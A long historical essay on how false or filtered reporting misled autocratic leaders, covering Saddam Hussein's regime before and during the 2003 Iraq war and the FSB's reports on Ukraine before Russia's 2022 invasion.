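Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and the Kurds in the 1980s. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the United Nations required it to give up all weapons of mass destruction. By 2003 it had no stockpiles left, but few people in its government could be sure of that.

Saddam was partly responsible for the doubt. When he told members of the Revolutionary Command Council that Iraq had no such weapons, someone suggested that the regime say so to remove all doubt. He refused because he thought Israel might then attack. His habit of compartmentalisation added to the doubt. Woods said that nobody in the system seemed to know all of its parts. After Hussein Kamel, who had run the military industries, defected in 1995, officials panicked and destroyed documents and equipment without keeping a clear record of what they had destroyed.

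Aziz later recalled that Saddam did not tell his generals until December 2002 that they would have to fight without banned weapons. The news surprised them and damaged their morale, because his boasts had led many to think he had something in reserve. Even after the war, some senior officials who had never seen any banned weapons still thought another unit might have hidden them. At least one was impressed by how sure the CIA had been.

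Misinformation about the weapons thus went from the leader to his subordinates. Saddam knew more than his generals but let them believe Iraq had a weapon it did not have, and some of them must have planned for war on that assumption.

In 2024 Steve Coll, drawing on tapes he had obtained through a lawsuit, added another explanation for Saddam's behaviour. He argued that Saddam thought the CIA knew nearly everything, including that Iraq had no banned weapons. If so, Saddam would have taken the accusation that it had them as a pretext and seen little point in disproving it. The Joint Center's account puts more weight on his wish to keep his neighbours unsure whether Iraq had such weapons. The two explanations are compatible, but in Coll's, Saddam misjudged American intelligence, and he could have done so without any Iraqi official lying to him.

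### A war like the last one

In early 2003, Saddam and many of his senior men expected, at worst, a bombing campaign followed by an occupation of southern Iraq. He thought the regime would survive this, as it had survived the loss of the Kurdish north after 1991.

He based this view on what he had seen the Americans do. They had left Vietnam after losing 58,000 men, and by Hamdani's count Iraq had lost 51,000 in a single battle with Iran. In 1991 they bombed Iraq for weeks before they dared to send in ground troops, then stopped short of Baghdad and let much of the Republican Guard escape. When Iraqi agents plotted to kill the former president George H. W. Bush in 1993, the United States fired 23 cruise missiles at an intelligence headquarters at night. It withdrew from Somalia after 19 soldiers died in Mogadishu. It fought Serbia over Kosovo from the air, and in Afghanistan in 2001 it left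 most of the ground fighting to local allies.

Most of these observations were accurate, and someone predicting from the previous ten years of American behaviour would have thought a march on Baghdad unlikely. Some of Saddam's officers agreed with him. The commander of the air force said after the war that he had expected the Americans to carry out some operations in the south and then go home. The director general of the Guard's general staff thought they would go to Basra, perhaps as far as Amara, and stop there. Neither man had any reason to flatter Saddam by then, although commanders whose forces collapsed may have had a motive to say that nobody could have foreseen what happened.

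Saddam also had his own reasons to watch Iran and the Iraqi Shia more closely than the United States. Iran had fought him for eight years, and the Shia had nearly overthrown him in a few weeks. In the summer of 2002 the army held an exercise called Golden Falcon to prepare for an Iranian invasion. The defence minister told Saddam it was the widest and most successful exercise of its kind, but the Joint Center found no sign that the two corps involved had carried out any significant manoeuvres.

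Saddam's forecast of a limited war looks much less reasonable by February 2003. The United States was moving a large army into Kuwait, which it had not needed for the punitive air strikes of the 1990s, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed what American politicians were willing to risk. Iraqi embassies reported the build-up. The military attaché in Qatar counted between 15,000 and 18,000 troops arriving, and the head of military intelligence told the Iraq Survey Group that one could follow much of the build-up on the internet.

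The best evidence of Saddam's motivated reasoning comes from 1994. He moved two Republican Guard divisions towards Kuwait, then withdrew them after American troops deployed to the region. Afterwards he told his officials that four great powers had come to him and had only handed him a memo. The threat of force had worked on him, but he presented the episode as proof that his enemies were weak. He also counted the 1991 war as a victory because his regime survived. Since he took both a retreat and a defeat as evidence of American weakness, it is hard to see what he would have accepted as evidence against it.

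Saddam counted on France and Russia to oppose an attack because both had valuable contracts in Iraq. In October 2002 the Iraqi ambassador in Moscow passed on an assurance from Russian intelligence contacts that Russia would not let the United Nations authorise one. The ambassador may have reported this faithfully, and the Russians may have meant it. Saddam's mistake was to think that Russian opposition in the Security Council could hold back the American army.

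Saddam's actions suggest that he believed his own forecast. He refused requests to mine the Gulf and to strike Kuwait first. When the commander of the northern region began planning to put explosives in the oilfields, Saddam stopped him within 48 hours. He left the bridges standing, probably because he would need them to move troops against a revolt. These decisions make sense for a ruler who expected to stay in power, but they are not conclusive, because he gave other reasons for some of them. He said he didn't want to give the American president an excuse for war, or to go down in history as the man who destroyed Iraq's wealth.

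### The plan of December 2002

For years the army had planned to defend Iraq in depth. Its regular corps would hold lines along the Tigris and Euphrates, with the Republican Guard behind them, and the plan had different versions for an attack from the north, west or south. On 18 December 2002 the Guard's chief of staff called its commanders together and gave them a new plan, with Qusay present.

He showed them a map of central Iraq with Baghdad inside four coloured rings. The innermost ring was red, with a blue one about ten kilometres outside it, a black one about seven kilometres beyond that, and then a yellow one for reconnaissance troops. One Guard division would defend the north of the city, another the south and a third the east, with special forces and the Special Republican Guard in the west. When the Americans reached the first ring, all the units would wait for Saddam's order and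 then fall back together to the next. They would repeat this until they reached the red ring, where they would fight to the death.

The Joint Center says in one place that the generals, with few exceptions, applauded the plan, and in another that several of them gently raised doubts. The plan took no account of the rivers and bridges around Baghdad. To carry out its retreats, officers from different divisions would have had to coordinate closely while under air attack, but the security services had discouraged them from talking to each other. Hamdani objected that nobody knew yet how the Americans would attack, and that crowding troops around the cities would not help against American aircraft. Qusay replied that Saddam had already signed the plan and that the generals had to make it work.

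Almost everything known about that meeting comes from Hamdani, who hated the plan, though his sketch of it closely resembled one that the coalition had obtained in February 2003. Another Iraqi general said that concentric rings were standard doctrine at the Iraqi staff college, which had taken them from Sandhurst, the British military academy, so the idea was less eccentric than Hamdani made it sound. But there was very little staff work behind it. One division commander said that the officers who had to carry out the plan could take notes but not have copies. Ali Hassan al-Majid recalled that the planners met five more times before the war and discussed how to coordinate the defence only once.

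Since 1995 Hamdani had argued instead for replacing the heavy divisions with light infantry that would fight and withdraw, as the Vietnamese had done, because American aircraft could see and destroy any large armoured unit. In 2003 he proposed using Iraq's towns and cities as cover to reduce the advantage of American technology. This plan required small groups of well-trained soldiers in or near the cities, led by officers who could act on their own. A ruler afraid of a coup was unlikely to want such forces there. In 1995 one of Saddam's closest associates had warned him that troops near population centres were open to infiltration and must not mix with the locals.

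Hamdani had no clear orders, so he asked the Guard's chief of staff which plan to prepare for, and got evasive answers. From mid-February he moved his troops out of their barracks on his own authority and, by his account, prepared more than 7,000 positions for armoured vehicles. A security chief reported him for it, and he had to persuade Qusay that he meant no harm.

### Did Saddam's subordinates mislead him?

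Saddam's subordinates could have misled him about the state of his own forces and about American intentions, and the four tests give different results for each.

Many subordinates knew the true state of Saddam's forces and misreported it. The air force officers had written down their real conclusion before they changed it, and the weapons developers knew that their designs were fake.

It is less clear that Saddam believed them. His secretary said that by 2003 Saddam was largely unaware of the army's weaknesses, and Aziz thought false reports of readiness had led him to misjudge whether Iraq could deter an attack. But the Iraq Survey Group also found that Saddam knew his subordinates tended to lie. He used to check their claims by visiting units himself, but did so less by 1998 as he became more reclusive. He did know that the air force was weak. Two months before the invasion he ordered it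 to stay out of the war because its aircraft would be worse than useless, and his men hid them in palm groves or buried them in sand.

A true report might have led Saddam to spend less on weapons that did not exist, or to repair some vehicles, but it probably would not have changed how he organised the defence of Iraq. He already knew that the army lacked training, maps of the capital and contact between its commanders, because he had imposed these restrictions himself to prevent a coup.

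The case that Saddam's subordinates misled him about American intentions is weaker still, because they may not have known better. The head of military intelligence claimed that most well-informed Iraqis outside the inner circle had secretly expected an occupation, but he said so after the occupation had begun, and other senior officers remembered expecting a limited war.

The intelligence services also had little opportunity to slant their judgements of American intentions. In the autumn of 1990 Saddam told his advisers that he had forbidden the services to draw conclusions about America from the press and from political analysis, because that was his own speciality. They could count troops, but he would decide for himself what the troops were there to do. In 2002 he drafted a speech to the party which said that the United States would not attack because it already had what it wanted in the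 region. Aziz, a senior adviser, did disagree and got him to cut some of the language, but Saddam returned to the theme in public a month before the war.

Saddam's secretary thought a better argument could have changed Saddam's mind, and compared him to a computer that made good decisions when it received reliable information. But the secretary had told the generals to make Saddam happy, and some of his colleagues accused him of helping to deceive the president, so if false reports were the whole problem, he carried a good part of the blame.

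Two earlier crises support the Joint Center's doubt that accurate reports would have saved Saddam. In 1990 his chief of staff told him he would lose a war over Kuwait, but he stayed there and lost. In 1994 his division commanders told him the Guard could not fight the Americans, but he pulled back only after American troops arrived.

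## Iraq, March and April 2003: what the front reported to Baghdad

The war began on 20 March with an air strike on Dora Farm, a house in Baghdad where the Americans thought Saddam was staying. He had reportedly not been there since 1995. He went with his bodyguards to his personal secretary's house to find out what had happened. For the rest of the war he moved between safe houses. Ministers he wanted to see had to travel in relays of cars with black curtains, and could not bring a phone or even a watch. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis thinks these precautions helped keep the leaders alive but made them much less able to follow or direct the fighting.

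Historians have better evidence of what Baghdad heard from the front than of what officers told Saddam before the war. The Americans captured a military intelligence log covering 20 March to 2 April, along with reports from army, party and militia units. Historians can compare these records with the known movements of coalition troops and rely less on what prisoners remembered.

### Victories on the Euphrates

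While British troops closed off Basra, the US 3rd Infantry Division drove north-west through the desert on the far side of the Euphrates. The 1st Marine Division crossed the river at Nasiriyah and advanced between the Euphrates and the Tigris. The Americans mostly went around the towns on their way. The Fedayeen Saddam, a militia of regime loyalists, came out of the towns in pick-up trucks to attack the tanks, and died in their thousands. Reports like these went up to Baghdad:

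| Date | What Baghdad heard | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | The 11th Infantry Division counter-attacked near Nasiriyah and destroyed six tanks for the loss of one | Most of the division had dissolved under the first ground attacks |
| 28 March | A militia regiment forced an American column near Diwaniya to withdraw | The Americans destroyed the regiment and moved on |
| 31 March | Party fighters and the Republican Guard drove the Americans from Hindiyah with great losses | American attacks towards the town had become heavier the day before |
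| 8 April | Air defence units were having success against enemy aircraft | American troops had entered Baghdad to stay |

Early in the war, one regional air defence commander claimed that his men had "averted or downed" more than 130 missiles, helicopters and aircraft. The Joint Center suspects that air defence officers remembered the reported execution of their commander at the start of the 1991 war.

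Baghdad had some reason to believe the reports from the Euphrates, because the towns were still in Iraqi hands. Iraqi leaders assumed that an invader had to capture or besiege each town to protect its supply lines, so they thought a town that hadn't fallen must have beaten off an attack. American units also attacked the edges of some towns and then left, to pin down the defenders or mislead them about the direction of the advance. When the Marines pulled back from Diwaniya at the end of March to hide their next move, the regime counted this as another success.

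A party official who saw the Americans leave may have believed that he had driven them off. If so, his report was an honest mistake. The numbers of destroyed tanks are harder to excuse. Soldiers often overcount the vehicles they hit, but in one report the Fedayeen claimed 42 tanks and 49 armoured personnel carriers destroyed near Karbala on 25 March alone.

Some people on the spot could see more. Lieutenant General Yahya Taha, a retired naval officer advising the governor of the central Euphrates region, noticed in Samawa on 28 March that American tanks were penning the defenders in while supply columns drove past to the north. He could have concluded that the main force was already well past him, but the Joint Center found no sign that anyone sent such an analysis to Baghdad.

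Taha soon had nobody to report to. Around 29 March he lost contact with the governor, whom Baghdad had just dismissed and would reinstate three days later. By 31 March he thought only about 200 fighters were left in Samawa, and on 3 April the town's leaders disappeared without telling even their guards where they were going. The defence ministry, shocked to learn that Samawa was about to fall, ordered Taha to organise the defence of Diwaniya. Two days later it called him back to Baghdad to run the military academy.

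Some bad news did reach Saddam. He told his ministers that Najaf was about to fall and that even the party was in trouble there. He sent the interior minister out of the room to order a withdrawal, but the minister could not reach the governor either.

### The information minister

On 31 March the information minister, Mohammed Saeed al-Sahaf, told foreign reporters that Iraqi fighters had pushed the enemy back into the desert and destroyed 13 tanks. Western audiences found him absurd and called him "Baghdad Bob". The Joint Center concluded that he was largely repeating what the leadership was hearing from the front.

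The captured reports support this, since al-Sahaf's figures were lower than those the Fedayeen were sending their superiors. Four days earlier the defence minister, Sultan Hashim, had also told a news conference about heavy American losses. He said the region's deputy commander had just told him that the enemy had withdrawn because of them. But a wartime spokesman would probably have claimed victories whatever he heard, so al-Sahaf's speeches alone are poor evidence of what he believed. On 7 April, with American tanks in the city, he was still dismissing reports of a breakthrough as propaganda.

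Hashim may have had doubts too. In the same week he set up a committee to find out how the Americans were fighting. It correctly reported that they were avoiding the towns, seizing the roads in and out, and attacking in several places at once to confuse the defenders. But it explained their sudden appearances by claiming that Chinook helicopters could carry heavy tanks, which they can't. Either few people saw the report or those who did ignored it. The claim about the helicopters would not have pleased anyone in Baghdad, so it was more likely an honest attempt to explain something the committee did not understand.

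### An army from Jordan

By early April, Saddam had decided that the advance from the south was a feint and that the main attack would come from Jordan, in the west.

The idea of an attack through Jordan had some basis in fact. On the first day of the war, military intelligence logged the loss of at least 34 observation posts near the Jordanian border. Coalition special forces were operating there, and many of the men at such posts had abandoned them after American aircraft dropped more than a million leaflets. On 22 March an officer recorded a "massive presence of armor" in Jordan, although the coalition troops in the area were lightly armed patrols. Three days later military intelligence logged about sixty tanks and armoured vehicles near the Iraqi town of Rutba. A border commander passed on a rumour from people arriving from Syria that the enemy would open a front through Jordan, and Iraqi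 intelligence heard from Jordanian drivers that 10,000 Israeli soldiers were waiting in Jordan.

The Russians seemed to confirm it. According to a letter that reached Saddam's office around 24 March, Russian sources inside the American headquarters in Qatar had learned that the United States had given up on occupying Iraq's cities and planned to cut the country off from its western borders. Jordan had supposedly agreed to let in the US 4th Infantry Division, which Turkey had refused. The letter is evidence of what the Iraqis were told, but it doesn't prove that the Russians had such sources or believed the story. A second message, dated 2 April, was much more accurate. It placed the heaviest concentration of American troops near Karbala, but predicted that they would wait until about 15 April to attack Baghdad.

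Officers may have found it safer to report a second invading army than a defeat, because nobody had to admit to having failed. Flattery, the usual explanation for false reports, does not account for these, since the news was unwelcome to Saddam. False reports of victories on the Euphrates probably contributed indirectly, because if militiamen were stopping the Americans in the south, it was easier to believe that the main American force was somewhere else.

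### The objection

Hamdani, whose Republican Guard corps faced the American advance, expected the main attack to come through the Karbala Gap, a passage between the city of Karbala and a lake. At the start of the war he ordered troops across the Euphrates to guard it. The Guard's chief of staff cancelled the order because Saddam wanted no Guard units west of the river, where they might be trapped if the bridges were destroyed. Hamdani had already sent two battalions across, and he hid this from his superiors, even though he argued with them more openly than any other officer did.

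He also sent out patrols, and one of them found a large American supply base in the desert west of Najaf. The base made little sense unless the Americans were coming up the west side of the river. But Hamdani mistook the Marines' feint towards Diwaniya for a major attack, and he did not realise until 2 April that they would reach Baghdad from the east.

On 30 March Hamdani asked Qusay to send the Al-Nida armoured division south and the rest of another division across the Euphrates to Karbala. The chief of staff told Hamdani that he wasn't fighting according to the plan, and Hamdani replied that the Americans had wrecked it. The only reinforcements he received were part of one special forces battalion.

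Three days later Qusay called the senior commanders together. Hashim brought an order from Saddam, who would not be available for two days. Hashim told them that the fighting so far had been an American trick and that the real attack would come from Jordan. The Al-Nida was to move to the north-west of Baghdad, and the army was to lay minefields on that side of the city. Hamdani objected that this was the opposite of what his troops were facing, and that the Americans would have Karbala by nightfall.

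Qusay hesitated and asked the others for their views. Hashim said he didn't know whether Hamdani was right, but that they should do as Saddam had ordered. The army's chief of staff said they must all be "100 percent with Saddam". The Guard's chief of staff blamed Hamdani for the casualties. Qusay then sent the Al-Nida to the north-west and ordered all units back to the east bank of the Euphrates, abandoning Karbala.

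This account comes from Hamdani, who had lost a battle and needed to explain it. American analysts questioned more than 110 Iraqis for the study, posing as military historians and treating some to lavish dinners. US officials found the accounts credible because many were similar, according to a New York Times article excerpted by HNN, a history news site. The Al-Nida's commander confirmed the order to move but dated it to 1 April, so the generals may have been arguing about a move that had already begun.

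The Joint Center considers Saddam's interference the largest cause of the army's complete defeat, and says it left the defenders of the Karbala Gap unable to hold off the Americans for more than a couple of hours. This may overstate the effect of the Jordan order. The Americans were already breaking through a brigade at Karbala when the generals met, and the Al-Nida had too few men left to do much there.

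The fate of the bridge behind Karbala depended more on earlier orders. Hamdani had asked on 23 March for permission to destroy it, and Saddam refused. Hamdani had explosives placed anyway and gave the colonel there a written order to detonate them when the Americans approached. But Hamdani's chief of staff cancelled the order because he feared that security men would kill Hamdani if the bridge was destroyed. Qusay gave permission at the meeting on 2 April, and minutes later Hamdani heard that the bridge was already under attack.

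The explosives damaged only one of the bridge's two spans. That night the Guard's chief of staff still believed the bridge was gone and thought helicopters had brought the American tanks across. He ordered an immediate counter-attack, although Hamdani warned him that only the Americans could see in the dark. By dawn the attacking force had lost all its tanks.

### The memorandum of 6 April

On 6 April the defence ministry told its units in a memorandum, "We are doing great", and reminded staff officers to "avoid exaggerating the enemy's abilities". Armies often tell their men not to spread gloom, but an officer who read this would also have known that his superiors wanted favourable reports.

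It came too late to mislead Saddam much. According to Tariq Aziz, Saddam spoke that same day like a man who knew the regime was finished. He sometimes watched Western satellite news, and some truthful reports were also reaching him. Yet around midnight he gave orders to divisions that no longer existed. He accepted only late the next day that the army could not defend Baghdad.

### Reports that never came

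Bombing, broken communications and desertion would have left Baghdad badly informed even if every officer had been honest. *Why Was the Iraqi Resistance to the Coalition Invasion So Weak?* (Hosmer 2007) attributes the rapid collapse to a combination of causes. Hosmer's full study for RAND, an American research organisation, treats poor morale as the central one. Most of the army went home, and the coalition captured only some 7,000 of about 350,000 Iraqi troops, compared with more than 85,000 captured in 1991.

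The Al-Nida began the war with 13,000 men and more than 500 armoured vehicles. It never fought American ground troops. By the time it received the order to pull back to Baghdad, it had fewer than 2,000 men left, and it got about fifty vehicles across the last river. Its commander told interviewers that air attacks on one of his brigades were so continuous that he could not keep count of its losses. He had a satellite phone but feared that using it might draw an air strike. After the bombing cut his main communication lines, he spent much of his time driving from unit to unit.

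Missing reports can make the overall picture too optimistic even if nobody lies. A unit that survives a skirmish can claim a victory, but one that has been destroyed or whose men have deserted sends nothing, so its last message, which may be optimistic, goes uncorrected. After the Americans smashed the militia regiment near Diwaniya on 28 March, apparently nobody was left to tell Baghdad that the Americans had changed direction.

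Saddam's coup-proofing made the loss worse. According to RAND, the army, the Guard and the militias had separate chains of command, so headquarters could not easily check one force's reports against another's. A colonel at an air base in Baghdad said that he never received any orders. A Guard colonel said that Qusay sent an armoured unit a new handwritten order every morning, each contradicting the last, and that every move exposed more of the unit's tanks to American aircraft.

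### What accurate reports could have changed

The American advance depended on long lines of unarmoured supply trucks, but the Iraqis sent their most determined fighters against tanks. RAND considers this a major flaw in their strategy. If accurate reports from the Euphrates had shown Baghdad by late March that the Americans were driving past the towns, it might have sent the Fedayeen after the fuel trucks instead.

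It is less clear that accurate reports would have led Saddam to destroy the bridges. Former commanders said that he kept them intact partly because he was sure the Guard would repel the Americans and then need the bridges for counter-attacks. News of how many guardsmen had deserted might have changed his mind. But he also wanted the bridges for use against an uprising, and an accurate report from the front would have made him more afraid of one.

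Qusay heard an honest warning about the Karbala Gap on 30 March and again on 2 April, but chose to follow his father's orders. By then the missing information was less of a problem than Saddam's absence and the other generals' refusal to contradict him.

Better reporting probably would not have saved the regime. The Joint Center judged that Hamdani's proposal to fight in the cities would not have changed the outcome because the disparity between the two forces was so great, and the same reasoning applies to better reporting. But the United States lost 109 people killed in action up to 30 April, and a well-informed enemy could have killed many more.

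False reports of success may also have spared Iraqi civilians a longer and more destructive war. RAND argues that Saddam's confidence in his strategy kept him from more drastic measures, such as systematic fighting in the cities and destroying whatever the invaders might use. He expected resistance to force a settlement that would leave him in power, and each false report gave him another reason to wait for it.

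## Russia before February 2022: the FSB's reports on Ukraine

Putin had the Fifth Service of the FSB, an agency he once directed, to interpret Ukraine for him, whereas Saddam had forbidden his intelligence services to interpret the United States. In the years before the invasion, the Fifth Service ran agents in Ukraine, paid politicians, commissioned opinion polls and prepared to install a new government in Kyiv.

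Outsiders know about this work mainly because Ukrainian officials showed captured and intercepted material to journalists and researchers. Some Russian officers have also talked anonymously. The fullest account is Miller and Belton's *Russia’s Spies Misread Ukraine and Misled Kremlin as War Loomed*, which the Washington Post published in August 2022. Ukraine's services had an interest in discrediting the FSB, but Western officials confirmed key details to the reporters.

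### The Ukraine desk

The Fifth Service's Department of Operational Information has a section for each country it covers. According to RUSI's report of March 2023, the FSB seems to have received orders in July 2021 to plan an occupation of Ukraine. The department then turned its Ukraine section into a separate Ninth Directorate under Major General Igor Chumakov, which grew from about two dozen staff to more than 200. Ukrainian officials, citing intercepts, told Miller and Belton that the unit began growing in 2019, from 30 officers to as many as 160 by the summer of 2021. On either count, it grew at least fivefold.

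The FSB used bonuses and free housing in Moscow to recruit officers to the directorate from its other branches. Each new officer was assigned part of Ukraine and drew up lists of people to work with and people to remove. These officers did not necessarily run the agents themselves because, according to RUSI, the FSB lets whoever recruited an agent keep handling him where possible. The directorate had to find out which agents Russia already had and decide what each should do. Ukrainian officials told RUSI that in the autumn of 2021 agents began taking holidays at short notice in Turkey, Cyprus and Egypt, where they met their handlers. The planners thus learned how good the agents were largely from the handlers, who had good reason to praise them.

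Russian services prefer to recruit a senior politician or official who then builds his own network. Many of its members think they are doing him favours and don't know that Moscow is involved. Such a network can look impressive on paper, but its members are loyal to their patron, who may leave the country when fighting starts.

Ukrinform's *RUSI report highlights role of Russia’s intelligence services in aggression against Ukraine* names Volodymyr Sivkovich among the men who helped coordinate the agents. He had been deputy secretary of Ukraine's security council under Viktor Yanukovych, the pro-Russian president whom protesters drove out in 2014. According to IStories, a Russian investigative outlet whose account the Rainforest Journalism Fund published in English, Sivkovich fled too, and Russia gave him protection, an office in central Moscow and a staff to gather information on Ukraine.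 Ukrainian prosecutors accuse him of running a senior officer of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, as an agent. The night before the invasion, the officer allegedly held back a warning that Russian forces in Crimea were about to attack.

Viktor Medvedchuk, who co-led Ukraine's main pro-Russian party, was the most important politician on Russia's side. Putin is godfather to his youngest daughter. Medvedchuk's television stations attacked President Volodymyr Zelensky, and officials told Miller and Belton that his companies passed money to pro-Russian groups. His associate Oleh Voloshyn denied that they had known of the invasion plan or tried to overthrow Zelensky.

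### Flats in Kyiv

In the last days before the invasion, FSB officers told informants in Kyiv to pack up and go, but to leave their keys behind. On 18 February Igor Kovalenko, a senior officer who handled Ukrainian politicians, asked a subordinate for the address of a flat overlooking the Dnieper and the contact details of the informant who lived there. The Ukrainians intercepted the exchange and later questioned the informant, who they say worked in Zelensky's government and admitted receiving the instructions. They also watched the flat, but nobody came to collect the keys.

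Ukrainian officials also say that the FSB had two governments waiting to take power. One centred on Yanukovych, whose plane landed in Belarus on 7 March. Intercepted data indicate that his security chief spoke three times over the following week with a senior officer of the FSB's Ukraine unit. Yanukovych's former prime minister called the idea of a plan to restore him "total nonsense". The other group gathered in the occupied south-east. One of its members, Oleg Tsaryov, said he had no agreement with anyone about a new government.

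The FSB's preparations for occupying Ukraine's regions were uneven. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the Ninth Directorate formed temporary task forces on the eve of the invasion, each led by at least a major or lieutenant colonel, to run the occupation in their assigned areas. But RUSI's *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes*, which Nick Reynolds and Jack Watling wrote in the first days of the war, says the directorate had planned administrations for Kyiv and the regions east of the Dnieper but not for the rest of the country, where resistance was most likely to last.

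### What Ukrainians told the pollsters

In April 2021 Research and Branding, a polling firm with close ties to the FSB, asked Ukrainians how they would regard a further advance by Russian forces. According to Miller and Belton, 84% said "occupation" and 2% said "liberation".

Another poll, in late January 2022, included detailed questions about war, such as whether people thought a "great war" was possible, whether they were worried for their families, and whether the army could fend off an invasion. In response to a question near the end, 48% said they were ready to defend Ukraine if necessary. Miller and Belton saw the 26-page document. Ukrainian officials told them that Sivkovich had commissioned the poll and received the results.

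Reynolds and Watling saw surveys from February 2022 that the Ninth Directorate had commissioned. In these, 40% said they would not defend Ukraine. With 12% undecided, that could be the other side of the Post's 48%, so the two accounts may describe the same survey, though neither says so. The February surveys also asked about trust:

| What Ukrainians said | Share |
|---|---|
| Trusted the army | 68% |
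| Thought the army could repel an invasion | 51% |
| Had a good opinion of regional and municipal governments | over 40% |
| Trusted the police | 28% |
| Trusted the presidency | 27% |
| Trusted the domestic security services | 23% |
| Trusted parliament | 11% |
| Trusted political parties | 8% |

People worried most about prices, and 44% expected to struggle with their utility bills. Nine in ten knew about the Russian build-up, but most did not think it would necessarily lead to an invasion.

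An official who hoped for an easy victory could find support in these figures. Hardly anyone trusted the politicians, and four in ten would not fight. About half of those who wouldn't fight said they would "adapt and survive" in a war, and they lived disproportionately in the south and east.

A careful analyst would have been slower to conclude that Ukrainians would accept Russian rule. People can despise their parliament without wanting a foreign army to replace it. Zelensky's approval rating was minus 34, yet a high proportion of respondents still preferred him to the other candidates. Ukrainians also had high trust in the army, which would do the fighting. Respondents to the April 2021 poll had already answered an almost direct question about whether the Russians would be welcome.

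Even a minority of 48% is an enormous number of people for an occupier. Ukraine had very roughly 30 million adults, so 48% of them would be about 14 million. If only one in twenty of those kept their word, Russia would face some 700,000 volunteers, several times the number of troops it sent to invade. The Ukrainian officials who spoke to Miller and Belton read the figure this way, but the FSB may have seen only that most Ukrainians had not said yes.

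Polls couldn't settle how people would behave once the bombing began, since most respondents didn't expect a war. Reynolds and Watling pointed out that air attacks often make civilians hate the attacker and that military losses can strengthen their will to resist, as long as resistance doesn't look hopeless. They also found that Kyiv, where trust in civil society was high, differed markedly from the south and east. A cautious report might have said that Russia could hope for acquiescence in some southern and eastern towns but was unlikely to get it in Kyiv, and that opinion could change quickly after an attack.

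Even Reynolds and Watling, who had no reason to please Putin, thought the surveys gave Russia some encouragement. They expected the Russian army to be capable of beating the Ukrainian one, and saw little sign that people in the east would miss their politicians. But they called the invasion a gamble. Nine days before it began, they wrote in *The Plot to Destroy Ukraine* (Watling and Reynolds, 2022) that Ukrainians would fight. They based this on interviews with Ukrainian officers and visits to their units, and could not have learned it from polls alone.

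According to *The Plot to Destroy Ukraine*, Russia used the surveys to work out which pressures would turn Ukrainians against their own government. Questions about bills and corruption may have suited that purpose, since they are useful for stirring up protests, but they are a poor guide to what people will do about an invasion. In *Russian Officials Predicted A Quick Triumph In Ukraine*, Reynolds told RFE/RL that the information was "very good" and that the Russians had misused it.

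### From the pollsters to Putin

Miller and Belton, IStories and RUSI all describe what the FSB told the Kremlin, but none has published a report that the FSB sent to Putin. Miller and Belton say it is unclear whether the poll results reached the Kremlin accurately.

If the Ukrainian officials are right, the January poll went first to Sivkovich, who had a personal interest in the result. A former FSB officer told IStories that the exiles around Sivkovich had to justify the money they had supposedly spent on agents, wanted to go home, and had already decided which posts they would take. After eight years abroad, they still pictured Ukraine as it was in 2014. The officer said General Beseda "happily carried all this information to the top".

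Operational officers wrote the Fifth Service's briefings, and Beseda's first deputy, Georgy Grishaev, and Grishaev's deputy, Dmitry Milyutin, were responsible for them. According to the IStories sources, the service's leaders checked nothing and accepted whatever suited them. One former employee recalled reports that Ukraine's regions had no real connection with Kyiv and needed only a nudge to go over to Russia. Another officer described dealing with Fifth Service staff who didn't recognise the names of the leading officials of a country they covered.

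FSB officers apparently held back other information. One FSB official said that when something serious came in, officers preferred to put it in a safe until the leadership asked for it. That would be enough to mislead Putin even if every number he received was accurate. A briefing could report that 67% of Ukrainians distrusted their president's office and 40% would not fight, but omit that only 2% expected liberation.

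Putin also had sources outside the FSB. Officials citing monitored communications told Miller and Belton that Medvedchuk was in direct contact with him, and was the loudest of several allies who said that Zelensky's government would collapse and Ukrainians would welcome the Russians. But Medvedchuk was not an independent source, because he wanted power in Kyiv and, like the FSB's exiles, stood to gain if Putin believed this. If Putin heard the same prediction from both, he may have taken their agreement for confirmation.

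The evidence for these claims varies a good deal:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 84% would call a Russian advance an occupation, and 48% would defend Ukraine | Documents that Ukrainian intelligence obtained |
| Few Ukrainians trusted their politicians | Documents that the Ukrainian authorities showed to RUSI |
| Sivkovich commissioned and received the January poll | Anonymous Ukrainian officials |
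| FSB officers arranged to move into flats in Kyiv | Intercepts, and informants' statements as Ukrainian officials relayed them |
| Medvedchuk spoke directly to Putin | Anonymous officials citing intercepts |
| The FSB told the Kremlin that Ukrainians would welcome the Russians | Anonymous officials, and anonymous Russian officers |
| FSB officers held back unwelcome information | Anonymous Russian officers |

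The documents and intercepts show what Ukrainians told pollsters and what FSB officers were preparing to do, but only anonymous accounts describe what reached Putin. Many of the people who gave those accounts had a reason to blame the Fifth Service. The Ukrainians among them were at war with it, and IStories reports that many of its colleagues in the FSB hoped its officers would face criminal cases. In *The Ukraine war and the shift in Russian intelligence priorities*, Riehle (2024) also says that the service's analysis pandered to the leadership, but he uses the word "reportedly" when he describes its optimistic content.

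In early 2021 the Institute of CIS Countries, a Moscow think tank close to the FSB, argued in a confidential report that Russia had to regain control of Ukraine to rid itself of an "eternal threat". The report resembles the false alarms in Egorov and Sonin's model more than a promise of easy victory. The institute's director, Konstantin Zatulin, told Miller and Belton that he had opposed using force, and he blamed Medvedchuk and other allies for the Kremlin's inflated hopes.

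### Who could have objected

Dmitry Kozak, a deputy chief of staff in the Kremlin and an old ally of Putin's, chaired a committee on Ukraine that coordinated the work of the army, the diplomats and the intelligence agencies. Ukrainian officials told Watling and Reynolds that it had been meeting for more than a year. But a smaller group planned the invasion, and during the pandemic few people saw Putin, because visitors had to quarantine for two weeks first. One Kremlin official complained that Putin saw no more than five people and that the staff were the last to learn of decisions. According to RFE/RL, Western intelligence noticed that his circle was shrinking, but it was unclear whether this was because of the virus or because he trusted fewer people.

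Washington had known about the plan for months by the time of the invasion. William Burns, the director of the CIA, and John Sullivan, the American ambassador, had told Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, that they knew. An essay republished by Geopolitic.ro (2023) notes that Putin still hid his intentions from his own troops. Russians who could have spotted problems therefore had no reason to look for them. In mid-February, Ukrainian agents inside Russia found stranded vehicles whose crews had traded their fuel for alcohol. An officer who knew he was about to invade a country would have had a strong reason to report the missing fuel.

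Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan, Russian journalists who specialise in the security services, describe the same problem inside the FSB. In a joint interview, Soldatov says his sources in its economic departments were surprised that nobody had asked them what an invasion would mean for Russia's economy and security. They had not heard of the plan, so they couldn't object to it. An analyst on the Ukraine desk could also have done harm with an honest answer. If asked whether Ukrainians trusted their parliament, he could truthfully have said that only 11% did, without knowing that a planner would take this to mean Kyiv would not resist.

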